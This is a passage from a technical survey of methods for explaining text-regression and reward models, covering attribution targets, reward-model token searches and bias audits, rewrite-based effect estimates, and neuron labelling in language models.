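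| | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 2 | Most likely answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Without the word | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 7 | 5.0 |

Removing the word lowers the expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible answers, by 1.8 points. But the probability of the written answer, "7", doesn't change, so an explanation of that probability would give the word a score of zero. The most likely answer doesn't change either, and the median is 7 with or without the word.

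Song and Bahri list which summary is the best prediction under each measure of error: the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the most likely answer if only an exact match counts. The mean is usually the best number to explain, even for a model that reports its most likely answer, because it changes smoothly and is in the same unit as the prediction. The most likely answer changes only in jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero, and removing a word often has no effect on it.

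Its gradient also shows what explaining "7" alone would miss. If each answer is a single token, a small increase in the logit of the number v, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, changes the expected value E at a rate of

p(v) · (v − E)

For the full review, the derivative of the expected value with respect to each answer's logit is 0.12 for 7, 0.36 for 8 and −0.48 for 2. The expected value is therefore most sensitive to the logit of 2, the least likely answer.

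A real forecasting example in *Jacobian Scopes* has the same problem. A small language model continued a series of two-digit numbers, and its probabilities formed a bell-shaped curve over about 20 possible values. Explaining only the probability of "84", the true next value, highlighted the inputs that favoured "84" but did not show their effect on the rest of the curve. The paper recommends explaining the model's confidence instead, which determines the curve's width. This works well for studying uncertainty, but an input can shift the whole curve towards higher or lower values without changing its width, and regression studies are usually most interested in that shift.

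#### Problems with the expected value

Computing the expected value exactly requires the probability of every number the model could write. In practice, people use a list of candidates or a sample of answers, and either can distort the word scores. If the list in the example left out 2, the word's score would be 2.4 instead of 1.8. If the software then rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the score would fall to 0.33.

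Rare answers can also dominate the average. A model that writes numbers with exponents might have a 0.1% chance of writing 7,000 where it should write 7, which would add about 7 to the expected value. A word that doubled this probability would get a score of about 7. Song and Bahri reduced such errors by training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on every digit. Using the median also guards against these errors, though in the example above it misses the word's effect entirely.

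Explaining a sampled answer adds random noise. If the software draws one answer from the full review and one from the shortened review, the difference averages 1.8, but it is zero in 40% of cases and has the wrong sign in 6%. Averaging 100 draws for each text reduces the standard error to about 0.3.

*llmSHAP* (2025), a paper on Shapley values for language models, warns that some of the axioms can fail when the model draws a new answer each time. A word with no effect could get a nonzero score because two draws differed. The method can store the answer for each set of words and reuse it, which keeps the total consistent, but the stored answers still depend on chance.

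### The Attribution Contract

Choosing a target is only part of specifying the question. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that word scores for a model that writes text have no fixed meaning until someone states five things, which Nguyen calls a contract. For an essay grader that writes "84", they could be:

- Score: the quantity to explain, such as the expected grade or the logit of one digit.
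- Conditioning: what stays fixed, such as the grading instructions.
- Output: the whole grade, or only its second digit.
- Process: how the model produces the output, here one digit after another.
- Eligible features: the parts of the input that can receive a score, here the words of the essay.

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, the explanation of "noir" concentrates on "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive scores, the explanation concentrates on "black". Both explanations are correct answers to different questions. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from the first explanation that the prompt hardly mattered.

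The same mistake is easy to make when the model writes a grade as text, such as "84". Once it has written "8", the probability that the next digit is "4" may depend heavily on that "8". An explanation of the second digit could then attribute little influence to the essay, even if the essay determined the first digit.

#### How much the scores change

Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on 120 short factual questions. The language model had 7 billion weights and wrote answers of up to 16 tokens. When all earlier tokens could receive scores, the model's own answer got 29% of the total absolute score, the question got 25%, and the general instructions got 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text.

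Keeping the answer fixed removed its 29% share and also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.63, and on average 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

Changing the score had a similar effect. The rankings for a token's logit, its probability and its log probability had correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 with one another. A probability and its logarithm can produce different rankings because integrated gradients average over a whole path, and the factor relating their gradients changes along the way. At any single point, that factor is the same for every token, so the rankings would be identical. The correlations come from one method and one kind of short answer, so they may be quite different for essay grades or prices.

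#### When the scores don't add up

The model in these tests is a mixture of experts, a design that many large language models now use. At each layer, it sends a token through only a few of many small networks. Along the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the real text, the choice of networks can switch suddenly. The switch changes the output but has no gradient, so the word scores don't include its effect.

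The gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output was large, and using more steps, the usual remedy, didn't reliably reduce it. The median gap was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the choice of networks fixed along the path, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

For 91% of the answer tokens tested, removing tokens in order of their scores affected the output more than removing them in random order. This ranking may be enough for someone who only wants to know which words matter most. But because of the 17% gap, the scores can't serve as an exact breakdown of a price or a grade, even when the choice of networks is fixed.

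## Replacing words and rewriting whole texts

Removing a word shows how much a prediction depends on it, while replacing it shows which other words would have raised or lowered the score. Replacement also keeps the text readable, so the model is less likely to be reacting to damaged input. The two methods can give quite different results. In the small film-review model, review B reads "not great". Removing "great" raises the rating from 40 to 50, but replacing it with "superb" raises the rating to 66, although "not superb" isn't praise. The unit h2 detects only "not" together with "great", a flaw that no removal from review B would have exposed.

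Most research on replacement is about reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt. The edits range from replacing one word to rewriting the whole reply.

### Scoring every possible one-word reply

If the reply is only one token long, a computer can try every possibility. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten open reward models as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. This method, called exhaustive token search, is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token replies.

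Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the Llama-based one put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, but the Llama-based model gave them mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that avoiding harm had more influence on the training of the Gemma-based model, and being helpful had more influence on that of the Llama-based model.

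That explanation is doubtful. Christian, Thompson and colleagues report in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that the developer trained both models on the same preference data, and they trace part of the difference to the language models the two were built on. Using 54 prompts and word lists from psychology, they found that Llama-based reward models rank words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones do, while Gemma-based models rank words about relationships higher. The difference is one of emphasis, since relationship words still outnumber achievement words in the Llama-based models' top ten, on average.

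They then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. The underlying language models' word probabilities showed the same gap before any reward training, which is good evidence that the token search found a real property of the models rather than a quirk of one prompt.

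#### Framing and word frequency

Changing "greatest" to "best" hardly affected the scores. Changing it to "worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but did not fully reverse the ranking. Code fragments scored badly for both "best" and "worst", and noncommittal replies such as "depends" scored well for both.

The models also distinguished more sharply between positive words when the prompt was about the best thing, and between negative words when it was about the worst. Nine of the ten models showed the pattern for "best", but only five did for "worst". Christian, Kirk and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people. They worry that asking human raters which reply is better, and never which is worse, makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies.

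Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This could simply be because positive words are more common, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each word's sentiment taken into account:

| Prompt | Models favouring common words | After accounting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "greatest" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "worst" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sentiment seems to explain most of the effect for "best". The result for "worst" is more convincing, because a surplus of common positive words would work against it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that the reward models inherit the preference from language models trained to predict the next word.

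#### Words for groups of people

Both models from the same developer gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary words for minority groups, even though the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever. The researchers compared the models' scores with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Out of more than 7,000 entries, "Black people" ranked about 200th among visitors but 6,591st on average across the ten models.

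The visitors are not a representative sample, and the models' rankings differed from theirs in many other ways. The visitors' first choice, "Universe", averaged 320th with the models. But a drop of more than 6,000 places was among the largest differences in the comparison.

The researchers think the models learned to penalise any mention of these groups because the groups appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected replies in the training data. A search for low-scoring strings of two or three tokens supports this. It returned strings containing "Jews" for both "greatest" and "worst". A model that merely rated the group badly should give the word a high score as an answer to "worst". The developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm the cause.

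#### How far one word goes

Reward models normally score sentences and paragraphs rather than one-word replies, and a word that scores badly as an entire reply may not lower the score of a paragraph that contains it. Even two-token replies are too many to search exhaustively, with about 66 billion combinations for a Gemma-based model.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues therefore used gradients to search for longer replies, though this method isn't guaranteed to find the highest-scoring one. The results resembled those for single words, but also showed how much testing single words misses. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 by itself and 9.05 with two asterisks on each side, which chatbots use to mark bold text. Many of the highest-scoring longer replies weren't grammatical.

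### Edits that reverse a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, edit full replies. They start with two replies to the same prompt and try to find changes that would make the reward model prefer the other one:

1. Choose one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity or verbosity.
2. Have GPT-4o identify the words in both replies that bear on that attribute.
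3. Have it edit the preferred reply around those words to make it worse on that attribute, and separately edit the other reply to make it better.
4. Score each edited reply and compare it with the unedited version of its rival.

An edit that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual. In the paper's example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the preferred reply is to revise bonding types and practise with a friend. Making this advice vaguer doesn't change which reply is preferred, but changing "practise with" to "copy from" does.

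Jiang and colleagues tested this on three small reward models. They found reversals in both directions for 69% of comparisons in a dataset about harmlessness, 80% in one about helpfulness, and 33% in one with much longer replies. Random edits by GPT-4o did so for 22%, 21% and 4%. Much of the difference comes from the instructions, which tell GPT-4o to edit each reply to reverse the model's preference, whereas the random edits are made without that aim.

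The share of comparisons that reverse when an attribute is changed measures how sensitive the model is to that attribute in general. Two of the reward models had the same architecture but different training data, and only one was trained on the harmlessness dataset. When the researchers made preferred replies worse, that model was the most sensitive to harmlessness, which suggests that the method can detect a known difference.

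Individual examples revealed faults that were not visible in the original scores. For a question about betting on dog fights, the same model correctly preferred a reply that avoided helping. But making that reply disrespectful or adding false information to it raised its reward. Adding tips on spotting winning dogs to the rejected reply also raised its reward, in one case above that of the preferred reply. The researchers found similar faults, especially the preference for disrespectful edits, in two reward models with 8 billion weights.

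Reversals are an imprecise measure because they depend on how far apart the two replies' rewards were to begin with. An edit that lowers the higher reward by 1.5 reverses a comparison between rewards of 3 and 2, but not one between 3 and 1. In an example about a stranger's phone number, five kinds of edit reversed one model's preference and only two reversed the other's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis. Part of the difference could be due to a wider initial gap between the second model's rewards, so the size of each change in reward is worth reporting too.

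Another problem is that an edit meant to change one attribute often changes others. A disrespectful version of a reply may also be longer or livelier, and the reward model could be responding to the length or liveliness instead.

### Rewriting a reply twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this problem for average effects. They try to measure how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, changes the reward when everything else stays the same. Comparing the average reward of long and short replies doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long replies may also be more accurate or better organised.

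A better method is to have a language model rewrite each reply with the instruction to change only its length. But language models tidy text even when told not to. If the original has typos and the rewrite doesn't, the difference in reward includes the effect of correcting the typos.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. A long reply becomes a short one, and the short one becomes long again. The comparison is between the two rewritten versions, both of which have been through the language model, and ignores the original. For a reply y that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

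R(y rewritten without it, then with it again) − R(y rewritten without it)

where R is the reward. For a reply that lacks the attribute, the language model first adds it and then removes it, and the subtraction again takes the version without the attribute from the version with it. The final estimate averages over many replies.

To see why this works, suppose the reward is the sum of a, for having the attribute, and c, for everything the rewriting might disturb. An original with the attribute scores a + c and its rewrite without the attribute scores c′, so comparing them estimates the attribute's effect as a + c − c′. A second rewrite, which restores the attribute, scores a + c″. Comparing the two rewrites gives a + c″ − c′, which averages to a if rewriting causes the same disturbances in both directions.

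Two of their examples show the difference:

| | Film review: effect of starting with a vowel | Answer about solid-state drives: effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 (vowel) | 0.134 (short) |
| Rewrite | −5.6 (consonant) | 0.174 (long) |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | −5.6 (vowel) | 0.163 (short) |
| Effect from one rewrite | −2.0 | +0.040 |
| Effect from two rewrites | 0 | +0.010 |

GPT-4o corrected the film review's many typos while changing its first word. A single rewrite therefore makes it look as though starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, when the typos caused the difference.

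Reber and colleagues had deliberately added those typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both made starting with a vowel look increasingly harmful. The double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero, as expected. In a second test, they estimated the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be about zero. When long reviews were mostly positive, the simple comparison was far off, the single rewrite was only slightly off, and the double rewrite remained stable. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

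#### When the errors don't cancel

The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction, and that they add to the reward separately, without changing how much the attribute matters. The effect of correcting typos wouldn't cancel out if GPT-4o corrected them only when making a review more positive, or if typos affected the reward only in positive reviews.

The attribute must also make sense for the text. When the researchers twice rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to change its sentiment, the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

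On popular reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite, and Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias towards long replies may be mainly an artefact. The eight randomly chosen length examples they print are consistent with this. With single rewrites, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average, but with double rewrites it scores higher in only five, by 0.002.

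But shortening a reply can remove details that lengthening it again doesn't restore. In one of those examples, a long reply about the website Digg scored 0.137, its short version 0.113, and the version lengthened again 0.110. If the model had rewarded the lost details, the double rewrite measures the effect of padding and misses the benefit of the information that long replies usually contain. Either could count as the effect of length, depending on the question. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

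### Finding attributes nobody thought to test

Contrastive explanations and RATE only test attributes chosen in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours replies with redundant spacing or invented facts.

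In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose such explanations for individual comparisons. Each explanation describes a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, such as restating the user's details. They test it by checking whether adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply raises that reply's reward, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring reply lowers that reply's reward. Training favours explanations that pass both checks.

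Across three reward models, the attributes from Jiang and colleagues' method passed both parts of the test in 19% to 23% of cases. Explanations from GPT-4o without special training passed in 35% to 38%, and those from the trained models passed in 38% to 48%. The test uses single rewrites, so side effects of a rewrite could make a wrong explanation pass or a right one fail.

He et al. used the behaviours they found to retrain the reward models, which raised one model's accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations accounted for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point improvement.

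### Effects on scores and effects on readers

None of these methods shows whether people would like the edited text better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using double rewriting to create pairs of replies that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for random choice. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the models favoured much more often than people did, but was only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

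A large effect on the score is therefore not a fault in itself, and removing it can make the model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on examples in which the worse reply had one of the five traits. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original models had already chosen the flattering reply less often than people did.

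## Seeing what a hidden unit responds to

Editing a text shows how the prediction changes, but not the network's intermediate computations. To study those, researchers first have to find out what each hidden unit responds to. They can visualize this in several ways, all of which leave something out.

### Colouring one text

An activation heat map shows one unit's activations on one text. The software records the activation at every token and shades the token by that value.

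In the small film-review model, the heat map of the praise unit h1 colours "great" at 1 and "superb" at 0.8 for review A, "great superb plot". Removing "superb" would still leave h1 unchanged. For review B, "not great", the map shows "great" in full colour, and only a separate map of h2 would explain the low rating.

A heat map can also mislead about which words caused an activation. In a left-to-right transformer, a unit that detects "not great" cannot switch on until "great", when the network has read both words. The map would colour "great" and leave "not" blank, although the activation depends on both. One way to find the cause is to apply occlusion and measure the change in the activation instead of the model's output. In the small model, removing either "not" or "great" from review B lowers h2 from 1 to 0.

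### Five units in a film-review model

Gradients work on hidden units too. In *Interpreting and Visualizing Neural Networks for Text Processing*, Roemmele trained a second model with the same design as the whisky model on 50,000 film reviews with ratings from 1 to 10. It had only five hidden units so that each would be easier to picture as a topic.

With a single hidden layer, the words that raise a unit's activation most steeply are simply those with the largest weights into it. Roemmele listed the top 20 for each unit and gave each unit a colour:

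| Unit | Highest-weighted words | Roemmele's impression |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | "worst" (0.652), "awful", "waste", "horrible" | Strongly negative |
| Purple | "sadly" (0.227), "mediocre", "disappointing", "certainly" | Moderate dissatisfaction |
| Red | "complain" (0.296), "ricky", "delicious", "likewise" | More positive |
| Brown | "planned" (0.323), "damn", "alan rickman", "pornographic" | Surprise |
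| Blue | "johnny depp" (0.279), "high hopes", "downhill", "roughly" | None from the list alone |

Only the yellow unit is easy to label. Roemmele had considered that units might correspond to genres, such as action or comedy, but they didn't. This isn't surprising, since the model was trained only to predict ratings accurately, not to keep each topic in its own unit. Like the whisky list, these lists don't account for how common a word is, so "killer snowman" may be in the brown unit's top 20 because of only a handful of reviews.

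Roemmele then compared two reviews of *Sleepy Hollow*, colouring each word to show which unit had the largest gradient for it. In a lukewarm review that the model rated 4, the words were all blue or purple. A hostile review that it rated 1 had more yellow and less blue. Roemmele tentatively suggested that purple reflected the disappointment in both reviews, yellow the outrage in the hostile one, and blue the lukewarm reviewer's early optimism about the film.

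In this colouring, a unit loses its colour both when it is off and when it is fully active, because a sigmoid unit's slope is as small near an activation of 1 as it is near 0. Roemmele took a missing colour to mean that the unit was off, but only the activations can distinguish the two cases. Roemmele also compared the activations, which confirmed the difference in yellow and blue.

### Collecting the strongest examples

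The software can colour one text, or it can run thousands of texts through the network and display the ten or twenty that activate a unit most. A person then looks for what those texts have in common. The display leaves out weaker activations, which may be far more frequent.

Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, used this method to find phrases that influence how people respond to a text. Their network passes BERT's embeddings to units that each cover a few neighbouring tokens, keeps each unit's highest activation in the text, and combines these values in a final layer. Training penalises strongly correlated activations so that the units pick up different phrases. Both outcomes they studied were yes-or-no, but they note that the method can be adapted to continuous outcomes by changing the training error.

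They first tested it on 28,386 posts about Covid-19 from the Chinese social network Weibo. The network had to predict whether a content filter would flag a post for containing a blacklisted phrase, so they knew the right explanation. The network was correct for 87% of posts, and the top phrases revealed at least five of the most common blacklisted ones.

The unit with the largest weight shows how top examples can suggest too narrow a label. The phrases that activated it most all mentioned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the blacklisted phrase was "Wuhan virus". The institute's Chinese name begins with the characters for "Wuhan virus", so the examples contained the blacklisted phrase.

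The other dataset consisted of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the outcome was whether the company responded in time. Some units were easy to label. All the top phrases for one contained "a pay day loan", and those for another contained contractions. Others were vague, such as the unit labelled "credit disputes", whose top phrases included "they were entered as if" and "items are blended into my". The network was right for 76% of complaints, but always predicting a timely response would have done about as well, because three quarters of the complaints in the sample had received one.

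#### From the network to its readers

These phrases explain the network's predictions. To claim that contractions make companies respond more slowly, one needs further assumptions, which Ayers and colleagues take from earlier work by Fong and Grimmer:

- The features that affect a reader depend only on the text that reader received.
- Anything else that influences the response is independent of the features the network found.
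- Any reader could have received any combination of those features.
- Readers received their texts at random.
- No feature is an exact combination of the others.

Estimating the effects with an ordinary linear regression also requires that the features don't interact.

The complaints probably violate several of these assumptions. Consumers choose which company to complain about, and a payday lender may be slow to answer every complaint, however it is worded. Ayers and colleagues think a causal reading of this dataset is unlikely to be valid. The estimates were also weak, with confidence intervals that included zero for five of the eight units they highlight. They recommend using the method to generate ideas for a controlled experiment that compares two texts differing only in the feature of interest.

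### One unit with several meanings

The main objection to top examples is that they can suggest a meaning that holds only for the texts searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through BERT. They treated each of the 768 numbers in its final sentence vector as a neuron.

Neuron 221 seemed to respond to different things in different datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, those about the meaning of songs activated it most. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

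Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. But both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all 768 numbers. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron is a meaningful part of the network.

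Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors and places sentences from different sources in separate regions. Along any direction, the most extreme sentences from a source tend to lie close together and resemble each other.

Some of the neurons' meanings carried over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. In 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. For 5.9% of pairs, the trend went the same way in both sources, about twice the rate expected if the trends in the two sources were unrelated.

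This matters for text regression because many models built on BERT attach the linear head to this vector. Fine-tuning changes the vector, so the exact numbers won't carry over. A label based on one dataset may be good enough for a model that only processes that kind of text, such as an essay grader used for a single question, though the grader's labels could fail as soon as the school sets a new one.

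Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every label on several datasets. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that many explanation methods produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. They argue for testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For top examples, that could mean repeating the search with random directions or an untrained network.

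### Synthesising an input

A search can find only what its texts contain. The alternative is to construct an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them along the gradient to increase the activation. This produces recognisable stripes and textures with images, but with text it produces vectors that don't correspond to words.

In the small film-review model, g and n are 0 or 1 for any real review. The highest possible value of h2 is then 1, when the review contains both "not" and "great". If g and n can take any value, setting g to 5 and n to 0 gives h2 = 4, so the unit appears to detect very strong praise. The starting point also matters, because a search that starts at the empty review, where h2 has a slope of zero, wouldn't move at all.

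Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, forced the search towards real words. At each position, the input is a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, and the mixture gradually concentrates on one of them. They applied this to a network trained on image captions. The resulting five-word phrases activated units more strongly than the best phrases from the captions:

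| Unit | Best phrase in the captions | Synthesised phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Food | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.4) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.5) |
| "Race" | "finish line at a horse" (9.5) | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (13.3) |

The synthesised phrases are hard to read, but they can correct a label based on captions alone. The synthesised phrase for the "race" unit shows that it responds to motorcycles as well as horses, while the captions suggest only horses. The synthesised phrases for the part of the network that predicts images also rarely included small words such as "a" and "in". The top phrases from the captions had made it look as though that part used these words, because the captions were all grammatical.

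Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, synthesised inputs that did not have to be real words. Across 924 BERT neurons, the synthesised one-token inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real words. The synthesised inputs were also unlike any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest one, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

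Baeumel and colleagues conclude that describing a neuron by the word that activates it most captures only 3% of what it can do. That seems too pessimistic, because BERT never receives the synthetic vectors behind this figure in normal use. No single word can produce the other 97% of the activation, and a user who wants to know why an essay got a low grade doesn't need it explained. The result is better evidence against unrestricted synthesis than against labelling neurons with words.

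### Mapping a whole layer

A projection shows a whole layer at once. Each text has one activation per unit, so in a layer of 1,000 units it is a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. The projection places these points on a two-dimensional map. The popular method t-SNE is designed to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours, but the distances between faraway groups carry little information and the axes have no meaning.

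Bitvai and Cohn used t-SNE to map the last hidden layer of their box-office network for the test films. Films with high revenue separated from those with low revenue, and this split closely matched the split between production budgets above and below $15 million.

The separation by revenue is less informative than it looks. The linear head computes the prediction from these activations, so films with very different predictions must have different activations. If the predictions are reasonably accurate, the films will tend to separate by revenue as well.

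The match with budget is more interesting because it suggests that the network inferred a film's budget from its reviews. But expensive films usually earn more, so a layer that represented only revenue would give a similar map. Bitvai and Cohn also don't specify whether this version of the network received metadata as well as reviews. A better test would check whether films with similar predicted revenues still separate by budget. If they did, the layer would have to contain information about budget itself.

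A projection can also hide an important difference between reviews. The small model has two hidden units, so a plot of h1 against h2 loses no information. It places review A at (1, 0) and review B at (1, 1). Projecting onto h1 alone puts both reviews at the same point, although their ratings differ by 30.

### Automatic descriptions and their scores

Nobody can label millions of units by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received texts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. A language model then received only the description and new texts, and predicted the activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept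 Descriptions* (2025) treats this study as the founding work in the area.

Two other scores require less compute and give the language model simpler tasks. In detection, it judges whether a text contains anything that fits the description. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens in a text fit the description. All three scores use only activations, so they would work just as well for the units of a regression model.

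But a good score doesn't always mean a good description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in texts where the feature was inactive, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that ignored the description and only counted marks, once it was told how many the inactive texts had, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that used the description scored 83.8%.

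The original neuron scores have a similar weakness. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, predictions based on GPT-4's descriptions had a correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. Each neuron's file lists its five strongest texts first, and a rule that used only this order reached a correlation of 0.227.

The descriptions still contain information. When Chen removed these clues by cutting ordinary text at random points, one scoring model reached 0.331 with the real descriptions of 49 features and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A score is therefore more informative when compared with the scores from shuffled descriptions and from rules that ignore the description.

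### Whether most neurons have one main job

Early results with these methods were discouraging. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's labelling project, recalls that it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

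A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, the activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or negative. Mixing examples from both poles can make a neuron look incoherent even when each pole has a clear function.

Cammarata attributes much of the remaining untidiness to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Faulty tools caused other cases. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only earlier words, while the neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

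The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. At weaker activations, the *Titanic* neuron also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentage a rough guide.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence. AI agents described neurons in another Qwen model. Given only the description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The language model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This largely solves the problem with synthesised inputs, because a language model's text consists of real words.

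#### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the apostle John as author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's top examples look unrelated, and the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

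In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

The critics mostly question how far the results extend. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, returns to the older concern that the result depends on the texts, and notes that this research is largely meant to anticipate behaviour in new situations. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear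 label, nobody can read that many labels for every token. inneratom-ai hasn't tested the 90% figure but plans to do so next.

#### Models with a numeric output

All this evidence comes from models that write text. Shone and Dunlap identify a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a tool related to the work in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). According to Elie's *J-space, open models*, the J-lens estimates how a change at one layer usually affects the last layer, then multiplies that estimate by the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores. A reward model has a linear head instead of that matrix, so the same calculation would give an effect on the reward but no word such as "John".

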